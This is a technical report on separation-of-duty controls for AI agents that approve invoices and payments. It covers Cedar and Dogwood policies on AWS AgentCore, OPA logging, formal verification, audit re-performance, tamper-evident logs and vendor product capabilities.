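| Equivalent | Both sets allow the same requests | Someone splits a rule in two without changing its effect |
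| More permissive | The new set allows everything the old one did, and more | Someone exempts managers from R1 |
| Less permissive | The new set allows only part of what the old one did | Someone bars clerks from approving |
| Incomparable | Each set allows something the other doesn't | Managers replace the `approvers` group |

In AWS's example, a developer splits a photo-sharing rule into two permits and a forbid for private photos. The tool reports the new version as less permissive because owners can no longer see their own private photos. A company could use such a comparison to block any change that makes `approve_invoice` or `release_payment` more permissive until a second person has reviewed it.

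The tool also finds permits that can never apply, permits that another permit makes redundant, and permits that a forbid always overrides. AWS runs checks like these when an administrator attaches policies to an AgentCore gateway, and rejects the change if they find an error. None of these general checks tests R1, because the tool has no information that entering and approving conflict.

### Proving the static version of R1

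The static version of R1 says that nobody may have permission both to enter and to approve invoices. Consider these two rules:

```
permit (principal in Group::"clerks",
        action == Action::"enter_invoice",
        resource);

permit (principal in Group::"approvers",
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
        resource);
```

The query joins two requests by the same person p about the same invoice i:

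allow(p, `enter_invoice`, i) ∧ allow(p, `approve_invoice`, i)

With these rules, it becomes

clerks ∈ groups(p) ∧ approvers ∈ groups(p)

The solver finds a solution easily. It makes up its own names, but in the company's terms the counterexample is Dana, a member of both groups, with invoice 4711. One way to fix this is to add a rule:

```
forbid (principal in Group::"clerks",
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
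        resource);
```

The query now also requires clerks ∉ groups(p), which contradicts its first part, so the formula is unsatisfiable. The rules keep the duties apart even if an administrator later puts somebody in both groups by mistake.

The standard command-line checks don't include this query. Cedar's `symcc` command examines one type of caller, one action and one type of object per run, but its `disjoint` check tests whether two policy sets ever allow the same request. The company can copy the rules for entering into one file and those for approving into another, then replace the action names in both with the same made-up name, such as `test_step`. If both files allow the same request, the person making it could do both steps. If the rules read the context, its fields need different names in each file, because the two calls have separate contexts. The command also ignores policy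 templates, so the company must first write out any permissions it grants through templates as ordinary rules.

The query uses one staff list for both requests, so it misses anyone who changes groups between the two steps. Preventing that requires the object version of R1.

### Proving the object version

For the object version, the question is whether the policies ever allow `approve_invoice` when the invoice's `entered_by` list includes the caller. Suppose the schema requires this list in every approval request, and somebody has added an exception for managers:

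```
permit (principal in Group::"approvers",
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
        resource);

forbid (principal,
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
        resource)
when { context.entered_by.contains(principal) }
unless { principal in Group::"managers" };
```

To run the test, the company describes the forbidden approvals in a separate file. This file is only for the analysis and must never go into the gateway:

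```
permit (principal,
        action == Action::"approve_invoice",
        resource)
when { context.entered_by.contains(principal) };
```

It then checks that the two files have no request in common:

```
cedar symcc --principal-type User \
  --action 'Action::"approve_invoice"' \
  --resource-type Invoice \
  --schema finance.cedarschema \
  disjoint --policies1 company.cedar \
           --policies2 own_invoice.cedar
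```

With E for the `entered_by` list, the solver receives

approvers ∈ groups(p) ∧ (p ∉ E ∨ managers ∈ groups(p)) ∧ p ∈ E

The check fails with a counterexample in which Dana belongs to both `approvers` and `managers`, and E contains Dana. Deleting the `unless` line makes the formula require both p ∉ E and p ∈ E, which is impossible, so the check passes.

The corrected rules still let an approver approve an invoice with no known author. The solver finds this if the test file also covers an empty list, with `context.entered_by.isEmpty() ||` before the existing condition. In the new counterexample, Lee is an approver, the list is empty, and the policies allow his approval. The longer Cedar version of R1 given earlier refuses approvals with an empty list, and it passes this check too.

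A policy set that refuses every request would also pass, so the company should run the `always-denies` check as well and expect it to fail. According to Cedar's documentation, when that check fails, the analysis returns a request that the policies allow, for example Lee approving an invoice that Dana entered.

### What the proofs leave open

The proof assumes `entered_by` is correct, so it doesn't help if an import program has recorded the wrong author. It covers only requests that match the schema, so the gateway must validate each one. The proof also can't reveal an approval made through `run_sql`.

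The solver also can't check whether the written rule is the one the company wanted. The exception for managers was a mistake if the company intended R1 to apply to everyone, but another company might have approved that exception. Someone who understands the business has to read the policies and the test file.

This problem is greater when software writes the rules. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a tool that turns written requirements into formal rules, including rules about sequences of calls. A rule can be valid in the policy language and still have the wrong meaning.

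### Sample policies that don't match their descriptions

AWS's post on temporal policies shows how easily this happens. It lists seven requirements for an agent that trades for a bank's clients, with a sample policy for each. Two of the mismatches came up earlier: one rule never checks the portfolio number, and another adds up price lookups instead of trades. There are several more:

| Requirement | Sample policy |
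|---|---|
| The agent must load the client's profile and portfolio before any trade | Applies to rebalancing a portfolio, not to the trading tool |
| The agent must have looked up the price within one minute of a trade | Requires a lookup within 30 seconds |
| The agent may not buy a security and then sell it at a loss | Matches, but the table of expected results describes selling and then buying |
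| The agent loses write access after 15 minutes without contact with the advisor | Permits writes only after 15 minutes without contact |

The last policy does the opposite of what the bank wants. It is a `permit` with an `unless` clause, so it stops applying as soon as the advisor gets in touch.

A more serious error appears when the policies run together. The post says a request proceeds if all policies permit it, but according to AWS's documentation, a request needs only one applicable permit and no applicable forbid. Five of the seven samples are separate permits for the trading tool, so satisfying any one of them is enough. The approval policy permits every trade below $25,000, so an agent could make any number of $24,000 trades despite the $60,000 limit. The agent could also make a trade of any size without approval once the advisor had been away for 15 minutes.

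The bank should write one broad permit for trades and a separate forbid for each requirement. For the advisor rule, changing `permit` to `forbid` fixes both errors:

```
forbid (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"execute_trade",
        resource)
unless temporal {
  formerly within 15m
    AgentCore::Action::"interact_advisor"::response{
      eventResource: resource }
};
```

### Why temporal conditions are outside the analysis

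According to InfoQ, AWS says that Cedar's analysis tools don't support temporal conditions, which is why it made Dogwood a separate language. A company that adds a temporal condition to its Cedar policy set can no longer formally analyze that set.

Cedar's formulas describe a single request with a limited number of unknowns. A temporal condition depends on a history of any length, and checking one like "somebody approved this invoice" means searching all of it. No procedure can decide, for every formula in full first-order temporal logic, whether some history satisfies it. Dogwood uses only a subset of that logic, but Cedar's compiler does not translate that subset either. When a call arrives, the gateway only has to test a formula against one recorded history, which is far easier.

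### Treating the history as an unknown

The company can recover part of the analysis by hand. Dogwood's interpreter replaces each temporal condition with a true-or-false field before Cedar decides, so it is possible to write a Cedar copy of the rules with those fields and analyze the copy. The solver then tries both values of every field.

This would have exposed the problem with AWS's trading policies. Let a mean that the profile check passes, b that the price is recent, c that the total is below the limit, d that an unused approval exists, e that the advisor was in contact within 15 minutes, and s that the trade is below 25,000 dollars. The sample policies and the requirements behind them are:

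samples: a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ s ∨ d ∨ ¬e

requirements: a ∧ b ∧ c ∧ (s ∨ d) ∧ e

Of the 64 combinations of six true-or-false values, the samples allow 63 and the requirements allow 3. An `implies` check tests whether one policy set allows only requests that another also allows. Here it would return a counterexample, which is a request that the samples allow but the requirements don't.

If this kind of check passes, the result holds for every history. A failed check may produce a counterexample that could never occur, such as one with an approval in the past hour but none in the past day. The company can exclude such cases by adding a condition to the test file.

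For R1, the check can prove that Cedar refuses an approval whenever `caller_entered_invoice` is true, but not that the field is true when it should be. A 24-hour window or a new session can hide Dana's entry, leaving the field false.

### Bounded tests and replays

A bounded test tries every sequence of calls up to a certain length. Take two people, one invoice and three actions: entering, editing and approving. Each call has 2 × 3 = 6 forms. Suppose each later call can also come within 24 hours of the one before or after a longer gap, and in the same session or a new one. The number of sequences with four calls is

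6 × (6 × 2 × 2)³ = 82,944

At one millisecond per call, running them takes about five and a half minutes. Two calls are enough to expose the weakness in R1 on AgentCore, because the test includes a case where Dana enters an invoice and then approves it in a new session. The test program must imitate AgentCore's sessions and check each outcome against a separate record of who did what. If it used the engine's own history, it would miss the violation that the engine misses.

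The modeling tool Alloy can do a similar search on a model of the rules. Practical Alloy's *A temporal logic primer* lists operators for past events, including `once` and `since`. Alloy's temporal logic orders events but doesn't measure hours, so the model has to represent the 24-hour window separately.

A test of call sequences up to a fixed length proves nothing about longer ones. For example, four trades of less than 15,000 dollars each can't reach a 60,000-dollar limit, so a test limited to four calls can't check that rule. Testing it requires longer sequences or a lower limit.

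The company can also replay recorded sessions through new rules, much as Kekatos and colleagues did with agent benchmarks. Real sessions contain odd sequences that a test designer might not think of, but they may contain few attempts to break R1. A replay can't show what an agent would have done after a refusal, because the recorded agent carried on as if its call had succeeded.

### Static checks on Datalog

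No procedure can compare all Datalog programs, but some simpler checks work on the rules alone. One is to check whether any relation depends on its own negation, as in "an invoice is supported if it is not supported". The rules for independent receipts pass this check because `Deny` depends on the absence of `Supported`, which depends on the absence of `Tied`, and no chain of dependencies leads back to `Deny`. The rules therefore give exactly one answer for any set of facts.

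Another check lists every rule that can lead to an approval and looks for any that doesn't test who entered the invoice. In Rego, this would find a colleague's extra `allow` rule for managers, unless a separate `deny` rule covers it.

For a stronger result, the company can limit the history to, say, three entries and translate simple, non-recursive rules into an SMT formula. A solver can then search all histories of that size. The company would have to write and test the translation itself, because Cedar's Lean proofs don't apply to it.

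## Decision logs and policy versions as audit evidence

A proof shows what a policy set would decide, but an auditor needs evidence of what happened. The evidence must show that the rule was in force for the whole period, that it covered every relevant action, and that someone authorized each exception. The auditor must also be able to reproduce any past decision.

### What an auditor has to establish

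The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of US public companies. Its standard for auditing controls over financial reporting, *AS 2201*, distinguishes a control's design from its operation. R1 is well designed if it would stop Dana from approving her own invoice, and it operates effectively if it did stop her. The standard ranks tests by the evidence they usually produce, from weakest to strongest: asking staff (never enough on its own), watching them work, inspecting documents, and carrying out the control again (re-performance).

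An auditor also can't infer that R1 works from the fact that nobody has found a bad payment. The PCAOB requires a direct test of the control, though a control can be effective despite an occasional deviation. The PCAOB is concerned with errors large enough to matter to the accounts as a whole, so a company may want stricter tests than its auditor does.

The period the evidence must cover depends on its purpose. An opinion on the controls applies to one date, and the evidence may cover less than a year. An auditor who relies on a control while auditing the year's accounts needs evidence for the whole period of reliance. If the company switched R1 from log-only mode to blocking in September, R1 might support the year-end opinion on the controls. To rely on controls from January to August, the auditor would have to test whatever the company used before the switch.

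In later years, the auditor needn't repeat the test of an automated control such as R1 if they verify that it hasn't changed since the last test and the controls over program changes and access still work. PCAOB warns that such a control also depends on its data and on assumptions that may stop being true. For example, R3 compares an amount with 10,000 on the assumption that the amount is in dollars. An invoice for 9,000 Kuwaiti dinars would pass, even though it is worth more than 25,000 dollars.

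If AWS runs the policy engine, the company's auditor may use a report by AWS's auditor. That report is evidence of operation only if it includes tests of operation. The company must still show that its own rules and settings were right.

Control AC-5 in SP 800-53, the security control catalog of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), directs organizations to document which duties need separation and to set access rights accordingly. NIST notes that violations can span several systems, so the company's evidence has to cover the purchasing portal and SAP as well as the agent gateway. Control AU-9, reproduced in STIGViewer's *Protection of Audit Information*, requires organizations to protect logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion, and to alert someone when any of these occur.

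Guidance on AI agents is newer. Jing cites a verification standard from the security group OWASP that requires application logic or a policy engine, not the model, to enforce access decisions for agent actions. Jing also cites a draft from the Cloud Security Alliance that has agents declare their intent before acting, so auditors can compare the declared intent with what the agents did.

### What each record needs

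To reproduce a decision, an auditor needs everything that went into it. To connect it to a payment, the auditor also needs the outcome. The table compares these needs with Open Policy Agent's log and with the records from a test of AgentCore:

| Field | OPA decision log | AgentCore gateway log and trace |
|---|---|---|
| Accountable party | In `input`, if the gateway sends it | Not shown |
| Agent | In `input`, if the gateway sends it | Not shown |
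| Tool and arguments | In `input`, if the gateway sends them | Gateway log |
| Facts used | Only those in `input` | Not shown |
| Policy version | Revision of the policy bundle | List of deciding policies, without versions |
| Verdict | `result` | Trace; the gateway log also shows refusals when blocking is on |
| Approval relied on | In `input`, if the gateway sends it | Not shown |
| Outcome | Missing | Gateway log |

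OPA loads its policies in packages called bundles. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a record that contains the bundle's revision, the complete `input` and the result. In the Rego version of R1, the gateway sends the history in `input`, so the log captures it. If the company loads the history into `data` instead, the log doesn't contain it, and the auditor needs a saved copy. The field `requested_by` is easy to misread because it identifies the program that queried OPA, so for a payment check it contains the gateway's address rather than identifying Lee.

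A policy can also fetch facts from a web service while OPA evaluates it. OPA can log the responses for later replay, but it drops them if the log record becomes too large. The gateway should therefore fetch the facts itself and put them in `input`. The gateway must also record the outcome of the tool call, because OPA decides before the tool runs.

AgentCore divides the evidence between two places. Kanno (2025) tested a refund tool with a 1,000-dollar limit in *Confirm policy determination results in LOG_ONLY mode of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Policy*. In log-only mode, refunds of 500 and 2,000 dollars both went through. Their entries in the gateway log differed only in details such as the amount, and nothing there showed that the 2,000-dollar refund had broken the policy.

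The verdict was in the trace, a separate record of the steps in handling a request. For a call that broke the policy, the trace contained `DENY`, the reason and the enforcement mode, but no caller, arguments or policy version. An auditor has to join the two records by their trace ID. Kanno tested the December 2025 preview, so later releases may record more. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore generated observability data* still lists metrics and traces for the policy engine, but no logs. Viewing the traces requires a one-time setup, so a company that runs in log-only mode without that setup will have no verdicts to show for that period. When the gateway blocks calls, its log does record refusals as errors.

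Every record should include the enforcement mode. Otherwise, the log from a month in log-only mode could list payments as refused when they had all gone through.

### Re-performing the approval of invoice 4711

Suppose an auditor samples Lee's approval of invoice 4711, which B1 submitted on Wednesday, 2 December. The gateway stored this record:

```
{"decision_id": "d-5093",
 "time": "2026-12-02T14:02:11Z",
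 "party": "lee",
 "agent": "B1",
 "tool": "approve_invoice",
 "arguments": {"invoice_id": "4711"},
 "facts": {"entered_by": ["dana"], "vendor": "V9",
           "amount": 18000, "invoice_version": 7,
           "caller_interests": []},
 "policy_version": "c41f",
 "mode": "enforce",
 "verdict": "allow",
 "approval": null,
 "outcome": "approved"}
```

The `approval` field is empty because this call didn't need an earlier approval. For `release_payment`, it would identify the two approvals that R3 requires. The test has four steps:

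1. The auditor fetches policy version c41f from the company's repository and checks its fingerprint.
2. The auditor restores the facts as they stood at 14:02 on Wednesday, using the finance system's change history and the register of interests.
3. The auditor evaluates the request twice in a separate copy of the engine, first with the facts in the record and then with the restored facts.
4. The auditor compares both verdicts with the recorded one.

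If the first evaluation gives a different verdict, the engine made an error or the record names the wrong policy. If only the second differs, the gateway sent the engine wrong facts, for example because an import program had replaced Dana's name with its own.

The policy and the facts both have to come from Wednesday. Suppose Lee buys shares in H3 on Thursday and declares them, and on Friday the company adds a rule that requires a goods receipt before approval. The auditor could then get four results:

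| Policy | Facts | Verdict | What it means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wednesday's | From the record | Allow | The engine applied the rules correctly |
| Wednesday's | Restored to Wednesday | Allow | The gateway supplied the right facts |
| Wednesday's | Today's | Refuse, under R4 | False alarm, because Lee bought the shares later |
| Today's | Restored to Wednesday | Refuse, no receipt | False alarm, because the rule came later |

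Suppose the log contained only "14:02, B1, `approve_invoice`, allow". The auditor wouldn't know which invoice B1 had approved. Even with the invoice number, the auditor couldn't tell which policy version applied or what facts the engine had received. Testing today's policy on today's facts would produce a refusal, but the log wouldn't show whether R4 had failed on Wednesday or Lee's circumstances had changed since.

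Each entry in the register of interests needs two dates: when the interest began and when it was declared. If Lee had owned the shares since spring but declared them only on Thursday, the restored facts would still produce "allow", because the register was empty on Wednesday. The check would have worked as designed, but the approval would have broken R4, and an auditor could see this only from the purchase date.

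AWS limits the context of a Cedar policy on AgentCore to the tool's arguments. The auditor would have to restore those arguments, the caller's identity and any claims from the caller's token that the policy reads. Kanno's records contain only the arguments. A temporal policy also needs the session's earlier events in their original order. The trace includes the exact time AWS used to order a request, but the company needs its own copy of the events. The company also needs the time of every policy change, since changing a temporal policy ends the session and its history.

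A program can repeat these decisions, so the company can check every one in the log instead of a sample. At 0.2 ms per evaluation, repeating a million decisions takes 200 seconds, not counting the time needed to assemble the facts. Even a perfect result would cover only the decisions in the log.

### Finding actions that are missing from the log

An auditor who samples from the decision log will never pick an approval that went around the gateway. The sample should therefore start from the finance system's list of approved invoices, which contains every approval however it happened. The company can compare that list with the decision log:

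| Finance system | Decision log | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | Allowed | Normal |
| Approved | Refused | Log-only mode, or a second route after the refusal |
| Approved | No record | Manual approval, a second route or a lost log entry |
| Not approved | Allowed | The tool failed, or the invoice changed before the approval took effect |
| Not approved | Refused | Normal |

Matching gateway decisions to finance system approvals by invoice number alone can produce false matches. For example, the gateway might allow Lee's approval, and Dana might then approve the same invoice through `run_sql`. The gateway should send the decision ID with each call, and the finance system should store it with the approval. The comparison should also check that both systems recorded the same accountable party. For manual approvals, the finance system needs a reliable record of which screen or program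 made the change.

A log can lose many entries when several programs write to it at once. In Jing's tests, the log was complete when cases ran one at a time, but it lost 9.66% of entries with two programs writing, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines were also torn, and the log reader skipped damaged lines without reporting an error. Jing's lock and forced disk writes ended the losses.

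At the two-writer rate, about 97 of 1,000 approvals would have no decision record, and in the comparison they would look the same as approvals that bypassed the gateway. Other software may lose far fewer records, but Jing's results show why a company should test its log under a realistic load.

Open Policy Agent (OPA) can also drop decision records if an administrator limits how many it logs per second. On AWS, the gateway dashboard uses sampled traces, according to AWS's *Gateway details*, so an auditor should count the stored records instead of using the dashboard's totals.

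Comparing the log with the finance system's records can't reveal a missing refusal, because a refused call never reaches that system. The gateway can make these losses detectable by numbering its decisions in sequence. If the log contains decisions 5093 and 5095 but not 5094, a record is missing.

### Masking, retention and tampering

Decision records contain bank accounts, names and amounts that most log readers don't need to see. OPA can remove or replace such fields before it sends the log, and it lists the affected fields in the record. However, removing a field that the policy reads makes re-performance impossible.

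R1 only tests whether two names are the same, so the company can replace each name with a code, as long as Dana always gets the same one. R3 tests whether the amount is above 10,000, so replacing the amount with a code wouldn't work.

When an auditor only needs to compare an argument, the log can store a digest of it, which is a fixed-length fingerprint of the data. An ordinary digest offers little protection for a bank account number, because an eight-digit number has 100 million possible values and a computer can try all of them in seconds. The company should use a keyed digest, which nobody can check guesses against without a secret key, and keep the key away from people who read the log.

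The company should keep full decision records until the audit for the period they cover is over, because they are the evidence for re-performance. The earlier advice to delete most arguments soon and keep only the party, action, object and time works for the action history, but would destroy this evidence. The company must also keep every policy version for as long as it keeps decisions made under that version. If OPA gets its facts from bundles, the company must keep the bundles too.

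To reveal tampering, Yuan and colleagues sign each record and link it to the one before. With ‖ meaning that one piece of data follows another, the link is

hₙ = SHA-256(recordₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Each log record can carry a digest, computed with a standard function such as SHA-256, that covers both the record and the previous digest. If someone changes record 100, its digest no longer matches, and neither does any later one. But the chain doesn't show whether records were cut off the end or whether an action was never logged. Someone who controls the log and the signing keys could also rebuild the whole chain. Sending the latest digest to a separate system every few minutes makes truncation and rebuilding detectable, except for records added since the last digest was sent. The digests should cover the masked records, so that auditors can verify the chain without seeing the hidden data.

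Open Security Architecture lists NIST's stronger options for AU-9, including hardware-enforced write-once storage, a physically separate system for the log, and a requirement that two people authorize moving or deleting records.

### Who may change the rules

People must not be able to edit the rules that bind them. If Dana could edit R1, she could add an exception for herself, approve her own invoice and restore the old rule. Every decision in the log would be correct under the policy version in force at the time, so an auditor who re-performed the decisions would find nothing wrong. The auditor therefore has to examine the policy changes too.

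People who enter, approve or pay invoices should therefore have no permission to change policies. Among those who do, a second person should approve each change c:

deny (p, `approve_change`, c) if (p, `edit_policy`, c) ∈ H

This is R1 applied to policy changes. The repository or deployment system has to enforce it, because a policy set that controlled its own changes could be edited to permit anything. If an agent drafts the change, the person it acts for counts as the editor. On AWS, the permissions to watch include `CreatePolicy` and `ManageAdminPolicy`, which AWS Fundamentals lists among those needed to create an AgentCore policy. AWS records when someone last updated a policy, but that date doesn't show what the old version contained, so the company also needs the repository.

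An administrator could also disable R1 without changing its text, for example by switching the gateway to log-only mode, moving an agent from Dana to Lee, or adding an exception. These changes need the same second approval. When an exception lets a call through, the record should identify the exception so that the auditor can check who granted it, when it ended and whether the compensating control took place. The PCAOB gives credit for a compensating control only if it is precise enough to prevent or detect a material error.

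Under AC-5, NIST also says that people who administer access control should not administer audit functions. CSF Tools' *AU-9(4)* gives the reason: privileged users who are themselves under audit may block the logging or alter the records. OPA makes this separation harder, because the rules that filter its log are Rego policies too. Someone who can edit R1 may also be able to add this:

```
package system.log

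drop if {
    input.input.subject.id == "dana"
}
```

With the filter in place, OPA would still check Dana's calls but stop logging them. The company can give the audit team sole control of the `system.log` package and have the gateway keep its own numbered record. The decisions on Dana's calls would then appear in the gateway's record but not in OPA's log, which would reveal the filter.

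## What products available in 2026 enforce

A company can buy much of this machinery instead of building it, but products differ in how much of a duty rule they can apply. A buyer can ask each vendor seven questions:

- Can the product refuse an approver who made the item?
- Does it remember actions across sessions and days?
- Can it count different people?
- Does it treat two agents of one user as one party?
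- Does it check a call and record it in one step, so that two simultaneous calls can't both pass?
- Can it demand an approval?
- Does it cover calls outside its own gateway or program?

The table below applies these questions to five products that check tool calls. AgentCore Policy checks calls that go through AWS's gateway. It left preview on 3 March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit is an open-source library that developers add to an agent's program. AI SDK, Vercel's agent framework, has a package that sends each call to OPA. Strata, an identity vendor, evaluates Rego policies on MCP calls, according to its *OPA Authorization*. C1, an identity-governance vendor, sells a gateway that scores each call for risk.

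| Question | AgentCore Policy | Microsoft's toolkit | AI SDK with OPA | Strata | C1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses the maker as approver | Documented, within one session | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code | Not documented | Not documented |
| Remembers across sessions and days | Documented as impossible | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code | Not documented | Not documented |
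| Counts different people | Documented as impossible | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code | Not documented | Not documented |
| Treats a user's agents as one party | Documented | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code | Possible with custom code | Not documented |
| Checks and records in one step | Documented for requests within one session | Not documented | Possible with custom code | Not documented | Not documented |
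| Demands an approval | Possible with custom code | Documented | Documented | Not documented | Documented |
| Covers calls outside its gateway or program | Documented as impossible | Documented as impossible | Documented as impossible | Not documented | Documented as impossible |

In the table, "documented" means that the vendor says its product has the feature. "Not documented" means that the vendor's description doesn't mention the feature, although the product may have it. For Strata and C1, the descriptions are a page on Rego policies and a launch announcement, so a buyer should ask both companies directly. Buyers can ask Google Cloud, Okta and other vendors the same questions.

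The AgentCore column covers only the policy engine. A company can still write its own check in the server behind `approve_invoice`, whichever product it buys.

### Checks when access is granted

Microsoft's identity service, Entra, checks for separation-of-duty conflicts when someone gives an agent access, not each time the agent makes a call. Microsoft's *Design Identity Governance Access Controls for Agents* describes access packages, which bundle group memberships, application permissions and directory roles. Agents receive a package instead of separate permissions, and the process includes approvals, expiry dates and separation-of-duty checks. SAP Access Control and the duty rules in Dynamics 365 also check permissions rather than individual agent calls.

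Suppose one package lets an agent enter invoices, another lets it approve them, and the company treats the two as a conflict. The two kinds of check would then give different results:

| Situation | Check when access is granted | Check on each call |
|---|---|---|
| A1 requests both packages | Refused | Runs only when A1 uses them |
| A1 can enter invoices and A2 can approve them, both for Dana | Allowed, if the check treats each agent separately | Refused when both steps concern the same invoice |
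| Lee wants an agent that enters some invoices and approves others | Refused | Allowed, as long as the invoices differ |
| The action history is missing | Still works | May let Dana approve her own invoice, unless R1 has its safeguard |

A check at the time of access can't replace R1, mainly because of the case in the second row. A company could close this gap by adding up the permissions of all Dana's agents, but that would also block the useful arrangement in the third row.

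Under Microsoft's guidance, each agent has an owner, who manages its credentials and settings, and a sponsor, who must justify to the business why the agent needs access. For an agent without a user, such as N1, it may be better to hold the sponsor accountable than the owner. But the guidance doesn't specify whether a sponsor is a person or a group. If the payables team sponsored N1, R1 would have no single person to compare with the approver.

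A product may also exclude agents like N1 entirely. Microsoft Agent 365, which manages a company's agents, launched on 1 May 2026. A week later, Heil (2026) reported in *Microsoft Agent 365* that the product covered only agents acting for a specific user.

*Control 2.8*, a guide to managing Microsoft agents, applies separation of duty to the people who build the agents. One of its tests checks that creators can't approve their own work. This restriction could stop Omar from changing B1's instructions without a second person's review, but it doesn't check what B1 does afterwards.

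### Why AgentCore can't count approvers

R3 needs two different approvers, but AgentCore's `count` counts approvals without checking whether they came from different people. AWS states this limit below its sample "approval threshold" policy. According to InfoQ, open-source Dogwood has a `count_distinct_within` operator, but AWS's AgentCore documentation lists only `count` and `sum` as aggregates.

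Adding the operator to AgentCore wouldn't be enough, because AgentCore keeps a separate history for each authenticated user, so each history contains only one caller. Callers can share a history on a gateway without authentication, but the gateway then has no verified names to count.

One workaround is to record the approvals as the result of a tool that Dana's own agent calls. AWS uses this design in *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language*, where a bank's agent calls `request_approval` and a supervisor answers. For R3, the company could add a tool called `get_approvals` and this rule:

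```
forbid (principal,
        action == AgentCore::Action::"Finance___release_payment",
        resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<gateway ID>")
unless temporal {
  formerly within 24h
    AgentCore::Action::"Finance___get_approvals"::response{
      eventResource: resource,
      input.invoice_id: context.input.invoice_id,
      output.approved: true }
};
```

The rule forbids a payment unless `get_approvals` has returned `approved: true` for the same invoice within the past day. For invoices over 10,000 dollars, the server behind `get_approvals` returns that value only after two people who didn't enter the invoice have approved it. For other invoices, the server can return the value immediately.

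Here the company's own server counts the approvals, and the policy only confirms that the agent requested the count. That count can be up to a day old. If somebody raises the payment amount in the meantime, the policy still permits the payment, so the server behind `release_payment` has to check the approvals again. A company that has this second check could omit the temporal policy with little loss.

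### Other AgentCore features that look like duty controls

AWS added several features during 2026 that can support a duty rule but don't contain one. AWS's *Release notes for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes them:

| Feature | Month | Use for duty rules | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | May | A tool server can ask for confirmation during a call | The question goes to the agent's user, who may be Dana |
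| Gateway-only access to Runtime | June | Stops callers from reaching an agent around the gateway | Doesn't close direct routes to the finance system |
| Rate limits | August | Can limit each caller by the name in the token | Limits requests per second or minute, and lets calls through if the limiter fails |
| Lifecycle hooks | September | A company's own function can refuse a tool call | Covers only agents on AWS's managed harness |
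| Step Functions connector | October | A fixed workflow can pause for a person's answer | The company must check who answers |

The lifecycle hook is the most useful of these for R1. It lets AWS's harness, the managed program that runs the agent, call a function that returns "allow" or "deny" before a tool call runs. The function could read `entered_by` from the finance system and refuse Dana's approval even on Wednesday, when her session history is gone. The company should test whether a tool call still runs when the function crashes, and whether the function receives Dana's verified identity.

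The rate limits are unsuitable for enforcing a daily spending limit. They can track a caller across sessions, but they count requests rather than dollars, and the way they behave when they fail is wrong for a financial control.

Temporal policies can't combine sessions either. One AWS page gives a limit of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's sessions as an example of a rule that can't be enforced however it is worded. Another AWS page recommends giving each user a fixed session ID to enforce almost the same limit. The two pages are consistent only because a fixed ID turns all of a user's conversations into one session.

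### How many conflict pairs fit

In August 2026, AgentCore's quotas allowed 25 temporal policies per engine and three temporal operators per policy. A later version of AWS's documentation lists the same quotas, and the release notes for September to November list no change. According to AWS's August announcement, the standard price includes the first 100 temporal policies per engine, four times what the quota allows. AWS may intend to raise the quota, but a company shouldn't plan on it.

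The number of conflict pairs that fit depends on how the company writes them. A pair needs one `forbid` rule if its steps have a fixed order and two if they don't. A policy can also combine up to three conditions, so one rule for `approve_invoice` could look for entering, editing or importing the invoice:

| Type of pair | One condition per policy | Three conditions per policy |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | 25 | 75 |
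| Either order | 12 | 37 |

The right-hand column is a best case. It assumes that conflicts share a later step and that AgentCore accepts "or" between temporal conditions, as it accepts "and" in AWS's examples. Spending limits and other temporal rules also count toward the limit of 25 policies.

AWS's mutual-exclusion example has no object key, so it blocks one action for two minutes after the other, even when they concern different accounts. If a company copied it for R1, Dana couldn't approve any invoice for two minutes after entering one, so the rule also has to compare invoice numbers.

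ERP rule libraries contain a couple of hundred risks. With 240 pairs of tools, each in a fixed order, and one condition per policy, a company would need ten policy engines. It could put groups of tools behind separate gateways, each with its own engine. But AWS requires every temporal condition to match events from the current gateway, so both tools in a pair must be behind the same gateway.

Ordinary Cedar policies have much higher limits. AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* lists a maximum of 1,000 policies per engine and a combined policy size of 200 KB per gateway. A rule about as long as the `forbid` for R1 takes roughly 400 bytes with a full gateway ID, so about 500 static rules of that length would fit.

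For an agent that only handles payables, 25 temporal policies would probably be enough. The 24-hour window and the separate histories are more serious limits because they can make even the first rule fail.

### Microsoft's toolkit

Microsoft's toolkit can allow a call, deny it or require approval, using rules written in Rego, Cedar or its own format. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* lists rules about sequences of actions as a planned feature, so a company that wants to enforce R1 has to supply the history of earlier actions itself.

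Strands Agents' *Agent Governance Toolkit* shows where that code could go. Strands Agents is a framework for building agents, and its version of the toolkit accepts two custom functions. One decides whose name the policy sees, so it can return Dana for both A1 and A2. The other adds facts to the request, so it can look up the invoice's authors and set a field called `other_author`. The field is true only if the invoice has a known author and Dana isn't among them. The policy is then short:

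```
policies:
  - name: independent-approver
    effect: allow
    actions: ["approve_invoice"]
    principals: ["User::*"]
    conditions:
      session.other_author:
        eq: true
```

This rule allows an approval only if the lookup has confirmed a different author. The integration denies any call that no rule matches, so Dana's approval fails. The lookup function needs the invoice number, but the documentation's example doesn't show the function receiving it. A developer should first confirm that it does, and set the error mode to "deny", because one of the other settings lets calls proceed after an error.

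The documentation for the Strands version lists three outcomes: allow, deny and "steer", which gives the agent guidance instead of a plain refusal. It doesn't list the approval outcome that Microsoft describes for the toolkit itself. A company that wants R3 on Strands would have to build the approval step separately.

Microsoft notes in its list of limitations that if a developer adds the toolkit but forgets to load the policy files, the toolkit allows all calls, and the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". AI SDK has an optional function, meant for local development, that also approves every call when no policy is configured. Each time an agent starts, a company can check for both mistakes by sending a test approval that R1 must refuse.

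Agent identities also began with `did:mesh` in the toolkit's Python version but `did:agentmesh` in its TypeScript version, so a rule written for one format would miss agents with the other. Microsoft planned to use a single format in version 4.0.

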